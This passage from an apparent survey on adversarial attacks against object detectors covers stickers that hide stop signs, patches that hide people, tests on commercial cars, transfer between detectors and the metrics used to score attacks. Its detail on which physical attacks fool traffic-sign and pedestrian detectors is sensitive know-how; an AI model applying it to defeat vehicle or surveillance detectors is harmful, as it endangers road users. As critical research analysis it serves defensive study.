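| YOLOv2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
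| Faster R-CNN, laboratory | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

Every figure is lower outdoors, and the drop is much larger for Faster R-CNN. Eykholt and colleagues observed that poor light, long distances and sharp angles hid the details of the pattern, leaving only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering visible. The stickers also failed when part of the sign was out of the frame.

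The Faster R-CNN figures probably overstate the attack's success, because the detector ran at its default confidence threshold of 80%. A sign with a score of 0.75 counted as hidden, whereas Chen and colleagues would have counted it as found. Eykholt and colleagues also give no rate for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, so the table does not show how many frames either detector would have missed without the attack.

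Eykholt and colleagues also made stickers to get YOLOv2 to report stop signs that weren't there, on a wall or a cupboard. This worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They call the results preliminary and suggest that they varied because these stickers were computed on fewer simulated views.

### Patches that hide people

All stop signs have the same shape and nearly the same colours, but people differ in clothing, build and pose, and have no fixed place for a patch. Thys and colleagues therefore computed their patch on many photographs of different people. They placed it at the centre of each person, randomly varied its size, rotation and brightness, and added random noise. Their loss combined the two print penalties with a detection loss for YOLOv2.

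They compared three detection losses on the INRIA photographs, at a confidence threshold of about 0.4. The table shows the share of people the detector still found. The clean images score 100% by definition, because the detector's own output on them was used as the list of correct boxes.

| Patch | People still found |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the class score | 77.58% |
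| Lowers objectness times class score | 39.31% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46% |

Lowering only the class score worked little better than random noise. It also tended to make the detector label people as another class. One of the patches that lowered the product of the two scores came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labeled it as a teddy bear.

These figures describe patches that Thys and colleagues pasted into photographs. They also printed a patch about 40 centimetres square and filmed a person holding it, but they report only that it worked "quite well" and that its position on the body mattered. Most failures with the pasted patches also occurred where the patch was off centre. They say their patches do not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

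The results in the second section for Wu and colleagues' patch also come from patches pasted digitally into images, so neither set of figures measures how often a detector using a live camera would miss a person with a printed patch.

### Patches rendered on real street photographs

Filming enough printed signs for reliable statistics would take a very long time. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, found a compromise between pasting and printing. They collected 14,651 traffic signs in street photographs from around the world and worked out, for each sign, how a patch stuck to it would look. The patch P is first distorted to match the sign's angle and then becomes

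α · P + β,

where α and β adjust its contrast and brightness to the light on that sign. To test the method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch, and chose the rendering that came closest to the photographs.

For each type of sign, they computed one patch from five photographs, with access to the detector's weights. The table gives the percentage of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled. YOLOF is a single-stage detector but, despite its name, not a version of YOLO. DINO is a transformer detector.

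| Patch, in inches | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 |
| 10 by 10 | 15.4 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| 10 by 20 | 22.4 | 42.7 | 35.4 |
| Two of 10 by 20 | 50.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks on road signs are less effective than researchers had believed. This holds for the smaller patches, which raised the failure rate by 11 to 24 percentage points, but less so for the largest, which made every detector fail on at least half the signs. Hingun's team chose the largest size because it is close to what Eykholt and colleagues used.

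The comparison with simpler tests casts more doubt on the earlier literature. Hingun and colleagues grouped the signs into 11 shapes and repeated the attack on synthetic signs pasted into photographs, the usual method at the time. Among signs that Faster R-CNN detected without a patch, the smallest patch succeeded on 73.1% of the synthetic ones but only 39.2% of the real ones. The largest patch succeeded on 99.6% and 82.0%. Shapes that were easy to attack in the synthetic test were not reliably easy to attack in the realistic one, so a simple correction factor would not fix the older numbers.

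Lighting affected the attack more than angle did. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the attack's success rate rose by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF. Shade weakens the attack by reducing the patch's contrast. According to the formula, on a shaded sign with α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, black and white pixels with values of 0 and 1 appear as 0.1 and 0.5, so the printed pattern keeps only 40% of the contrast available to a digital patch.

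Randomly varying the colours during the attack, as in EOT, did not help. Faster R-CNN's failure rate with the smallest patch was 15.4% without the variation and between 15.5% and 16.1% with it. The rendering leaves out printing errors, and an attacker with more than five photographs might do better, so the benchmark's figures could be too high or too low for real prints.

### Tests on commercial cars

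All these tests measure a detector on its own. A car's traffic-sign system adds further steps after detection. Its weights are also secret, so the attacker has to compute the pattern on a surrogate model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such attacks also work on other cars.

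They reproduced three published attacks that hide signs, including one by Eykholt and colleagues, and computed the patterns on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and a Faster R-CNN. They then drove four car models from 2023 and 2024 past the printed signs on the roof of a parking structure. Two of the cars recognize stop signs and three recognize speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

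Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other detectors.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. They also tested at 5 miles per hour. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 miles per hour, so the system had far longer than usual to detect it.

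### Why success per frame can mislead

In 2017, Lu and colleagues argued that a car would make the right decision because its detector was right in most frames. Eykholt and colleagues also assumed that a real system would probably follow the majority of its predictions, but they reached the opposite conclusion because their attack fooled the detector in most frames. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems do not necessarily decide by majority.

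Researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars tested still acted on the sign every time. Object tracking usually retains a detection for three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's location. An attack that hides a sign from such a system has to succeed throughout the approach, because a single brief detection defeats it.

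Wang and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose a car can detect a sign from a distance d, drives at speed v and needs a time t to memorize what it sees. It then has about m = d / (v·t) chances to memorize the sign. If the attack hides the sign with probability f at each chance, the probabilities that a hiding attack and an appearing attack succeed against the system are

S_hide = f^m  and  S_appear = 1 − (1 − f)^m,

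where an appearing attack makes the system report a sign that doesn't exist, and f is then its own success rate at each chance. When f varies with distance, the formula multiplies the values for the separate stretches of road.

Eykholt and colleagues' outdoor poster hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 72.5% of frames, and their stickers did so in 63.5%. If YOLOv2 had memory and five independent chances to detect the sign, the poster would hide it on only 20% of approaches and the stickers on 10%. An appearing attack that works only 20% of the time at each chance would succeed on 67% of approaches, because it has to work only once.

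Wang and colleagues applied the full formula to printed signs outdoors. They computed each attack on the same YOLO version they tested it on. The three attacks are RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). The table gives the share of frames in which each attack hid a stop sign, and the attack's estimated success against a system with memory.

| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
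| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average over distances | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| With memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but the detector finds it in 90% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. An average over all frames obscures this difference, which matters because the close-range detections are enough for a system with memory. EOT, used as a training loss, has the same weakness because it also averages over views.

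The estimates with memory depend heavily on t, which Wang and colleagues could not measure precisely. They averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour. For RP2, the formula gives roughly 20% at 35 miles per hour with t at 1 second, but practically zero at 25 miles per hour with t at 0.1 seconds.

The formula also assumes that the chances are independent, which is unlikely because the print, light and car stay the same throughout an approach. In the tests on real cars, every combination either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. If some approaches hide the sign completely and others not at all, raising an average to the power m underestimates how often the attack succeeds.

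Memory is also an unproven explanation for the attacks' failures on real cars. The one car without it was never fooled, and both successful attacks were on a car with it. Wang and colleagues call memory only a possible major factor. The cars' detectors may differ too much from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN for the patterns to transfer.

Memory changes which attacks look dangerous. Measured per frame on the detector it was computed on, SIB's hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as its appearing attack. With memory, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. A defence can then defeat a hiding attack by restoring one detection during the approach, but it must reject a false sign every time the detector could report it.

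## Transfer to detectors the attacker has not seen

Most printed patterns tried on commercial cars failed, possibly because researchers had computed them on other detectors. In tests on research detectors, the surrogate and the victim may differ in training images, backbone, overall design or input image size, and transfer depends on which of these differ.

### The same detector trained on other images

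In 2017, Xie and colleagues took the perturbations from DAG, which makes Faster R-CNN mislabel its proposals, and tried them on other versions of Faster R-CNN and R-FCN, a different two-stage detector. The table gives the mAP in per cent on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set. "07" and "07+12" are the years of the training data.

| Perturbation computed on | ZF, 07 | ZF, 07+12 | VGG-16, 07 | VGG-16, 07+12 | R-FCN, ResNet-50 |
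|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 76.40 |
| ZF, 07 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 74.01 |
| ZF, 07+12 | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 68.17 | 72.29 |
| VGG-16, 07 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 72.84 |
| VGG-16, 07+12 | 56.09 | 58.58 | 31.84 | 3.36 | 70.55 |
| Sum of both 07+12 perturbations | 13.15 | 2.13 | 28.92 | 4.28 | 63.93 |

The perturbation from the ZF detector with less training data cut the other ZF detector's mAP from 61.07% to 22.15%, but it cut the VGG-16 detector's mAP only from 69.14% to 66.01%. The two ZF detectors shared some training images, which could have helped, so Xie's team also trained two ZF detectors on separate sets of images. Perturbations still transferred between them, cutting mAP from 56.03% to 25.40% in one direction and from 58.70% to 30.41% in the other. Transfer between detectors with the same architecture therefore does not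 require shared training images.

### Why adding perturbations helps

The last row of the table shows a simple way to attack several detectors at once, which is to compute one perturbation on each and add them up. Xie and colleagues explain why this works on the detectors that supplied the perturbations. A perturbation r_A computed on detector A hardly changes the scores of a very different detector B, and r_B hardly changes those of A. For a linear score with weights w_B, adding both perturbations changes B's score by

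w_B · (r_A + r_B) = w_B · r_A + w_B · r_B,

and the first term is close to zero. The sum therefore does to B about what r_B does alone, and to A about what r_A does alone.

This argument does not cover a detector such as R-FCN, which was not used to generate either perturbation. R-FCN lost 4.1 points under the ZF perturbation, 5.9 under the VGG-16 one, and 12.5 under their sum, which is 2.5 more than the two separate losses combined. A threshold effect could explain the extra loss. Suppose a proposal's raw score for "car" is 1.0 above its score for "bus", and each perturbation narrows the gap by 0.6. The label then changes only when both perturbations are applied.

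The surplus did not appear in every test. Xie's team also summed four perturbations, two from detectors and two from segmentation networks, and applied the result to an R-FCN with a ResNet-101 backbone. The detector's mAP fell 15.7 points, from 80.20% to 64.52%, which is less than the 19.4 points obtained by adding the drops each perturbation caused alone. That test used only 110 images.

Adding perturbations together also makes the total change to the image larger. The four perturbations had average sizes between 0.0015 and 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the size of their sum was 0.0040. The sum would have been 0.0094 if they had all pointed in the same direction, and about 0.0048 if they had been at right angles to each other. The comparison is rough because the averages come from different images, but it suggests that different networks produce nearly unrelated patterns.

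R-FCN with ResNet-50 still scored 76.23% after Xie's team shuffled the rows and columns of the combined ZF and VGG-16 perturbation, so magnitude alone does not explain the drop in accuracy. But they did not try scaling up a single network's perturbation to the same magnitude as the sum, and it is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from combining networks.

### From one detector design to another

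In 2020, Chow and colleagues measured transfer across three detector designs. They used untargeted TOG, which raises a detector's training loss while keeping the perturbation within about 8 levels out of 255. The table gives mAP on PASCAL VOC in per cent and each surrogate's input size in pixels.

| Perturbation computed on | YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | YOLOv3, MobileNet | SSD300 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
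|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.43 | 71.84 | 76.11 | 79.83 | 67.37 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 (416) | 0.56 | 60.13 | 72.70 | 73.86 | 55.57 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet (416) | 74.62 | 0.43 | 73.27 | 75.27 | 59.1 |
| SSD300 (300) | 56.87 | 42.85 | 0.86 | 38.79 | 50.36 |
| SSD512 (512) | 56.21 | 46.00 | 58.00 | 0.74 | 35.98 |
| Faster R-CNN (600) | 79.47 | 68.60 | 75.80 | 78.09 | 2.64 |

TOG nearly always destroys the performance of the detector it was computed on, but no other detector in the table fell below 35%. Transfer also depends on direction. The two SSD detectors and Faster R-CNN all use a VGG-16 backbone, yet the perturbation computed on Faster R-CNN lowered SSD300 only from 76.11% to 75.80%. In the other direction, the perturbation computed on SSD512 lowered Faster R-CNN from 67.37% to 35.98%.

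Belonging to the same detector family did not guarantee transfer either. Against YOLOv3 with Darknet-53, perturbations generated on the two SSD detectors did far more damage than one generated on the other YOLOv3 model.

The older attacks on Faster R-CNN transferred unevenly. DAG and RAP lowered the scores of the four single-stage detectors by at most 3 points each, whereas UEA lowered them by 29 to 40. Chow and colleagues attribute UEA's advantage to its heavy distortion. They did not test random noise of the same strength, so some of the drop may not depend on the pattern that UEA learned.

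A perturbation can also fool the victim without having the intended effect. Chow and colleagues computed targeted perturbations on SSD300 for one photograph of a person and a bicycle. The vanishing perturbation also hid both objects from SSD512, but one of the two mislabelling perturbations made SSD512 report false objects instead, and the other failed.

### The same detector at another image size

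Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 accept images of different sizes, so an attacker may know the detector but not its input size. Chow and colleagues computed perturbations at one size, resized the perturbed images and ran the same Faster R-CNN on them. The table gives the mAP in per cent for square images with the stated side length.

| Attack, and size it was computed at | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
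|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.33 | 67.85 | 68.00 | 67.37 | 67.91 | 67.76 |
| TOG, 600 | 50.15 | 29.50 | 15.07 | 2.64 | 6.84 | 3.86 |
| DAG, 600 | 62.89 | 59.82 | 46.58 | 2.84 | 30.96 | 13.75 |
| RAP, 600 | 58.45 | 54.32 | 56.96 | 4.78 | 53.21 | 50.12 |
| UEA, 300 | 3.86 | 11.88 | 18.61 | 18.07 | 16.32 | 17.34 |

Under DAG, the detector scores 2.84% at the attack's original image size (3.56% elsewhere in the same paper) but 62.89% at 300 pixels, where it scores 65.33% on clean images. Shrinking an image weakens an attack more than enlarging the image does. Chow and colleagues resized by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies pixels instead of averaging them. Halving both sides therefore keeps only one pixel in four, while enlarging from 600 to 800 pixels keeps every pixel and repeats some.

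They chose this kind of resizing because it preserved the perturbations best. A system that averages neighbouring pixels would probably weaken the attacks further.

TOG remains more effective than DAG after resizing, perhaps because its perturbation has a much larger L2 norm. The norm cannot be the only reason, because RAP's perturbation has about five times the L2 norm of DAG's and still did less damage at 500, 700 and 800 pixels. On YOLOv3 with Darknet-53, TOG perturbations computed at 416 pixels left the detector with 25.26% mAP at 352 pixels and 12.16% at 480, so even modest resizing restored part of its accuracy.

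The detectors in that test also used different image sizes, which complicates the comparison between designs. A perturbation made on Faster R-CNN is shrunk from 600 to 300 pixels before it reaches SSD300, and this shrinking alone brings Faster R-CNN's own score back up to 50.15%. Resizing therefore probably explains a good part of SSD300's resistance. It does not explain why SSD512 fell only from 79.83% to 78.09%, because at the similar size of 500 pixels the same attack still reduced Faster R-CNN to 15.07%.

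### One loss for several surrogates

Adding finished perturbations increases the total change to the image. An attacker with a fixed budget can instead compute one perturbation on several surrogates at once. Nguyen and colleagues give the loss for M surrogates, used in an attack called CAT, as

L(x) = Σ_m α_m · L_m(x),

where L_m is the attack loss on surrogate m, and the weights α_m are positive and add up to 1. PGD then follows the gradient of L as usual.

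The weights affect a pixel's step only when changing that pixel moves the surrogates' losses in opposite directions. Suppose raising a pixel value by one level raises the first surrogate's loss by 0.8 and lowers the second's by 0.3. With equal weights, the combined change is 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, so an attack that minimizes the loss lowers the pixel value. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the combined change is 0.16 − 0.24 = −0.08, so the attack raises it. Changes that damage every surrogate get the full budget whatever the weights, and the attacker hopes that they will also damage an unseen detector.

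EBAD is a more recent attack of this kind. It uses PGD on a group of surrogates to make a detector mislabel objects, and it queries the victim between rounds to check the result and adjust the attack. EBAD does not need the victim's weights, but it does use the victim's output, so its success on that victim does not come from transfer alone.

In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD to perturb COCO images, with a perturbation budget of 10/255 and RetinaNet as the queried victim. They then ran other detectors on the perturbed images to measure transfer alone. They report testing 26 unseen detectors, but their table lists 23, some of which had served as surrogates.

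They also added random noise with the same budget, which shows how much mAP each detector loses to any disturbance of that size. The table below gives the percentage of clean mAP lost by detectors that EBAD neither used as surrogates nor queried. The IoU threshold is 0.5 for the attacks and presumably for the noise. The attack with two surrogates uses Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and the attack with four adds SSD and FCOS, a single-stage detector without anchors.

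| Victim | Random noise | EBAD, two surrogates | EBAD, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.32 | 15.14 | 23.29 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 2.41 | 7.03 | 9.45 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.54 | 16.61 | 25.47 |
| RTMDet-L | 3.78 | 7.41 | 9.88 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 2.91 | 5.82 | 9.14 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.45 | 4.12 | 6.06 |

RTMDet and Grounding DINO are the newer designs in this group, and Grounding DINO also learns from text that describes images. With two surrogates, EBAD lowered the performance of Grounding DINO's Swin-T version by 5.82%, twice the 2.91% drop from noise alone. For DETR, the drop from the attack was about three times the drop from noise. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that transferred attacks have less effect on recent detectors, and suggest new architectures and more training data as reasons. Part of Grounding DINO's advantage is general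 robustness, since plain noise also lowered its performance less than that of DETR or Faster R-CNN.

Attacks built using four surrogate detectors did more damage to every unseen detector than attacks built using two. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the surrogates, but their test cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of the number of surrogates or the particular detectors they added.

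### Small objects

Nguyen and colleagues also split the results by object size, counting objects as small below 32 by 32 pixels and as large above 96 by 96. The table shows the losses from EBAD with two surrogates, as a percentage of clean mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. These figures are therefore not comparable with the overall losses above.

| Victim | Small | Medium | Large |
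|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 27.23 | 16.93 | 13.50 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 27.98 | 17.61 | 17.52 |
| RTMDet-L | 17.06 | 9.25 | 5.40 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 13.88 | 7.28 | 4.27 |

Small objects lost the most on all four, and Nguyen and colleagues call for defences designed for them. However, the noise results are not split by size, and random noise may also do more harm to an object that covers only a few hundred pixels. Percentage losses can also exaggerate the difference, because detectors usually score lower on small objects. A five-point fall in mAP is a quarter of a 20% score but a twelfth of a 60% score.

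One exception is YOLOv3 with Darknet-53, itself one of the surrogates. It lost 20.83% on small objects and 22.37% on large ones.

### Patterns worn by people, in 2026

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether patterns for hiding people transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, found strong transfer within the YOLO family, where a pattern made to fool YOLOv5 hid people from YOLOv2 in 87.05% of cases. Patterns made to fool YOLO detectors had success rates of only 3.81% to 29.90% against Faster R-CNN. By contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* claims strong transfer between architectures for its attack, TriPatch, which lowers confidence, moves boxes and disrupts NMS together.

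The two tests differ in almost every respect.

| | AdvSerial | TriPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | texture covering about 85% of the body | one patch on the body |
| Test images | rendered people in roadside camera scenes | photographs from INRIA and COCO |
| Measure | share of attacks that succeed | mAP left, with the clean output as 100% |
| Unoptimized pattern on Faster R-CNN | 5% to 6% success | not tested |
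| From YOLO to Faster R-CNN | 3.81% to 29.90% success | 32.21% to 44.25% mAP left on INRIA |

The lowest AdvSerial figure is below the success rate of plain white, grey or random clothing, so that pattern did not transfer at all. TriPatch's results look much stronger. The patches from YOLO detectors reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP on INRIA almost as much as a patch computed on Faster R-CNN itself, which left 28.40%.

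But without a plain patch for comparison, it is unclear how much of TriPatch's effect comes from covering people up. In the test by Wu and colleagues described earlier, a plain grey patch reduced one Faster R-CNN's average precision for people by 39%. If TriPatch's patches hide people to a similar degree, covering would account for more than half of the precision lost under TriPatch.

The TriPatch range also depends on which axis of the table lists the victim detectors, and the accompanying text contradicts the table's labels on this. The range above follows the text. Under the labels, the range would be 1.15% to 36.86%, but then a patch from YOLOv2 would fool every other detector on INRIA better than that detector's own patch, which is implausible. Under the text's reading, YOLOv2 only has to be easy to fool.

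The results in AdvSerial are also inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report a maximum of 29.90% in their transfer test, but in a separate comparison their pattern from YOLOv2 succeeded on Faster R-CNN in 79.24% of cases at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The set-ups of the two tests must differ in some important way. Neither study establishes how well such patterns transfer to Faster R-CNN.

Transfer in AdvSerial also depended on direction. Patterns from Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, succeeded on YOLO detectors in 74.10% to 74.67% of cases, while patterns from YOLO succeeded on Deformable DETR in 16.19% to 61.90%. Huang and colleagues infer that the detectors' different output layers and training objectives cause this gap. Transformer detectors are not necessarily the best surrogates, however. When Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD on all pairs of seven detectors, the original DETR was the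 weakest surrogate on average, and attacks made with it removed 6.4% of the other six detectors' mAP.

The AdvSerial pattern made using YOLOv2 had mixed success against newer versions of YOLO. YOLOv8 detected 63.81% of people and YOLOv10 detected 67.05%, but YOLOv12 detected 92.38%. For six of the seven earlier patterns in the same test, each of these three models detected more than 90% of people.

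### Does a shared backbone decide transfer?

If two detectors share a backbone architecture, their features may be similar enough for one perturbation to disturb both. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, conclude that the backbone matters more for transfer than the rest of the detector. They fine-tuned six detectors and five instance segmentation models, which outline each object, on the driving dataset BDD100K. They then attacked each model with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 16/255 and ran all eleven models on the resulting adversarial images. The table shows the mAP of four of the detectors. Swin-T and PVT are transformer backbones.

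| Perturbation computed on | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | RetinaNet, PVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 31.8 | 28.7 | 29.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 17.0 | 2.2 | 12.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 18.4 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 18.4 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 0.34 | 11.5 | 0.01 | 7.5 |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 11.8 | 14.8 | 10.2 | 0.04 |

A perturbation generated on RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced Faster R-CNN with the same backbone to 0.34%, almost as low as a perturbation generated on Faster R-CNN itself did. When the detector design stayed the same but the backbone changed from ResNet-50 to Swin-T, Faster R-CNN kept 17.0%. Perturbations also transferred between ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101, though less completely.

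In the 2017 results from Xie and colleagues, too, a shared backbone helped transfer more than a shared task and design. A perturbation made on a VGG-16 segmentation network cut the accuracy of a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN from 68.88% to 56.33%, while one made on a ZF Faster R-CNN cut it only to 66.63%.

Other results show that a shared backbone is not enough for an attack to transfer. In tests by Chow and colleagues, perturbations generated on Faster R-CNN barely affected SSD, although both used a VGG-16 backbone. Nguyen and colleagues found that sharing a backbone helped for some detectors but not others. The next table averages their EBAD results for four victims with a ResNet-50 backbone, as a percentage of clean mAP lost. The noise figures come from their larger set of images.

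| Victim | Surrogates with ResNet-50 | Surrogates with other backbones | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 13.6 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 11.0 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| FCOS | 7.1 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| DETR | 7.8 | 7.9 | 5.5 |

Even the results from Chen and colleagues contain an exception. The perturbation from Mask2Former, a segmentation model with a Swin-T backbone, left Faster R-CNN with the same backbone at 22.4%, and all nine perturbations from models with other backbones did more damage. The strong evidence for their conclusion therefore comes from ResNets.

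Shared training images cannot explain the disagreement, because in all three studies the detectors compared were trained on the same dataset. Differences in attack strength probably explain some of it. Chen and colleagues allowed twice TOG's budget and four times as many steps. EBAD is weak even on its own surrogates, so it has little effect to transfer, and any benefit from a shared backbone would be hard to distinguish from noise. Differences in image size may hide the benefit in some of Chow and colleagues' detector pairs. None of this explains why the attack failed to transfer from Faster R-CNN to SSD512, where the image sizes were close and the attack was strong on Faster R-CNN itself.

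Other results from Nguyen and colleagues offer some support for the backbone's role. They replaced one of EBAD's two surrogates, the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN, with GLIP, which has a Swin-T backbone and is trained on images and text. The loss on Grounding DINO with Swin-T rose from 5.82% to 7.95%, while the loss on DETR with ResNet-50 fell from 16.61% to 12.50%. GLIP and Grounding DINO are also trained similarly, so the backbone may not be the only reason.

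A perturbation that transfers can have different effects on two models, even if they share a backbone. Chen and colleagues computed a perturbation on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 that also ruined the accuracy of Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model with the same backbone, but produced far fewer false objects there. They use such disagreements between two models to detect altered images.

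## How success is measured, and why published results disagree

Most papers report attack results as mAP scores. mAP depends only on how a detector ranks its boxes, so an attack can do great damage without changing the score much if the ranking stays nearly the same. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a success, so two teams can test the same attack and reach different conclusions.

### What mAP hides

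In the first section's example, a test set contains two cars, and the detector returns a correct car box with a score of 0.9, a wrong one with 0.8 and a correct one with 0.7. The AP for cars is 0.83. Suppose an attack halves the scores to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. The AP is still 0.83 because the ranking stays the same, but with a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector reports no cars.

This only happens if the evaluation includes low-scoring boxes. AP falls to zero if the evaluator first discards every box scoring below 0.5. In practice, Lee and Kolter's clipped patch removed 75% of YOLOv3's clean mAP at a confidence threshold of 0.001 and 82% at 0.5. Real attacks also rarely scale every score by the same factor. AP ranks the boxes from all test images together, so an attack that works better on some images than on others changes the ranking and usually lowers AP.

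Low-scoring false boxes hardly affect AP either. If an attack adds 100 false car boxes with a score of 0.6 to the clean output above, they rank below both correct boxes, so the AP stays at 0.83, even though the detector now reports 103 cars instead of three. If the same boxes score 0.95, they rank first and the AP drops to 0.02. An attack like Phantom Sponges, which raises the scores of false boxes only just past the threshold, can therefore produce many false detections while barely changing the detector's mAP.

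Averaging over classes can hide an attack on a single class. COCO has 80 classes, so if an attack cuts the AP for stop signs from 75% to zero and leaves the other classes alone, mAP falls by only 0.9 points.

### A success rate for each aim

Chow and colleagues supplement mAP with separate success rates for vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling. Let D(x) be the boxes that the detector reports for a clean image x, D(x′) the boxes for its perturbed version, N the number of images and t an IoU threshold. T(o) is the false label that the attacker chose for object o, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The rates are

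S_vanish = Σ_x Σ_{o∈D(x)} 1[ no o′ in D(x′) has IoU(o, o′) ≥ t ] / Σ_x |D(x)|,

S_fabricate = (1/N) · Σ_x 1[ |D(x′)| > |D(x)| ],

S_mislabel = Σ_x Σ_{o∈D(x)} 1[ some o′ in D(x′) has IoU(o, o′) ≥ t and label T(o) ] / Σ_x |D(x)|.

The vanishing rate also counts objects whose boxes have only moved. If a box 100 pixels wide slides 40 pixels sideways, its IoU with the old position is 0.43. At t = 0.5 the object counts as vanished, although the detector still detects it close to its original position. The rate ignores false boxes that appear elsewhere.

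The fabrication rate measures only whether an attack increases the number of detected boxes. An attack that hides five objects and invents four therefore counts as a failure, and an attack that adds one box counts as much as one that adds a thousand.

Under this formula, a mislabelling attack succeeds if a box has the label the attacker chose, even if the correct label remains. If the attacker chose "umbrella" and YOLOv3 reports one sign as both "stop sign" and "umbrella", the attack counts as a success. A wrong label that the attacker did not choose counts as a failure. Chow and colleagues therefore add a misdetection rate, which includes any wrong label on a well-placed box.

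The vanishing and mislabelling rates are measured against the detector's output on the clean image, so they include its false detections and leave out objects it had already missed. All three rates also depend on the confidence threshold, because D contains only reported boxes. Chow and colleagues counted the reported boxes at many thresholds and found that their vanishing attack greatly reduced the number at every one, so its success did not depend on choosing a favourable threshold.

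### Different meanings of the same terms

Suppose an image contains four objects and a vanishing attack hides three of them. The attack succeeds on 75% of the objects under Chow and colleagues' formula, but fails under the rule in *DPAttack*, which requires the detector to report no boxes at all. Nguyen and colleagues describe an "image-level blind degree", the share of images in which the detector still finds something. Despite the name, a lower value means the detector is blind in more images, and the value here is 100%. Nguyen and colleagues left such success rates out of their own comparison because each paper defines them to suit its own aims.

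"False positive rate" is ambiguous too. Nguyen and colleagues divide the false positives by the false positives plus the true negatives. That works for a classifier, but a detector's true negatives are the places where it correctly reported nothing, and there is no natural way to count them. *Daedalus* uses the same name for the share of reported boxes that are wrong.

Even "mAP" means different things in different papers. Nguyen and colleagues define it as an average over several IoU thresholds, but their main results appear to use only 0.5. Their YOLOv3 scores 52.80% on clean COCO images, and Redmon and Farhadi reported 57.9% for YOLOv3 at 0.5 but only 33.0% averaged over thresholds. Some patch studies, such as Thys and colleagues', use the detector's own output on clean images as the ground truth, so its clean score is 100% by definition. An mAP of 30% in those studies can't be compared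 directly with one measured against human annotations.

### Five attacks with ten iterations each

To remove such differences, Nguyen and colleagues ran five attacks under the same conditions in 2024. They used the 5,000 images of the COCO 2017 validation set and the published weights from MMDetection, an object detection library. Each attack had at most ten iterations. The full-image attacks had a budget of 10/255, but the two patch attacks, DPatch and DPAttack, could give their pixels any value because they were ineffective within that budget.

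The table shows the mAP in per cent after one and ten iterations. The falls are recalculated from the mAP values after ten iterations.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, 1 | Faster R-CNN, 10 | Fall | YOLOv3, 1 | YOLOv3, 10 | Fall |
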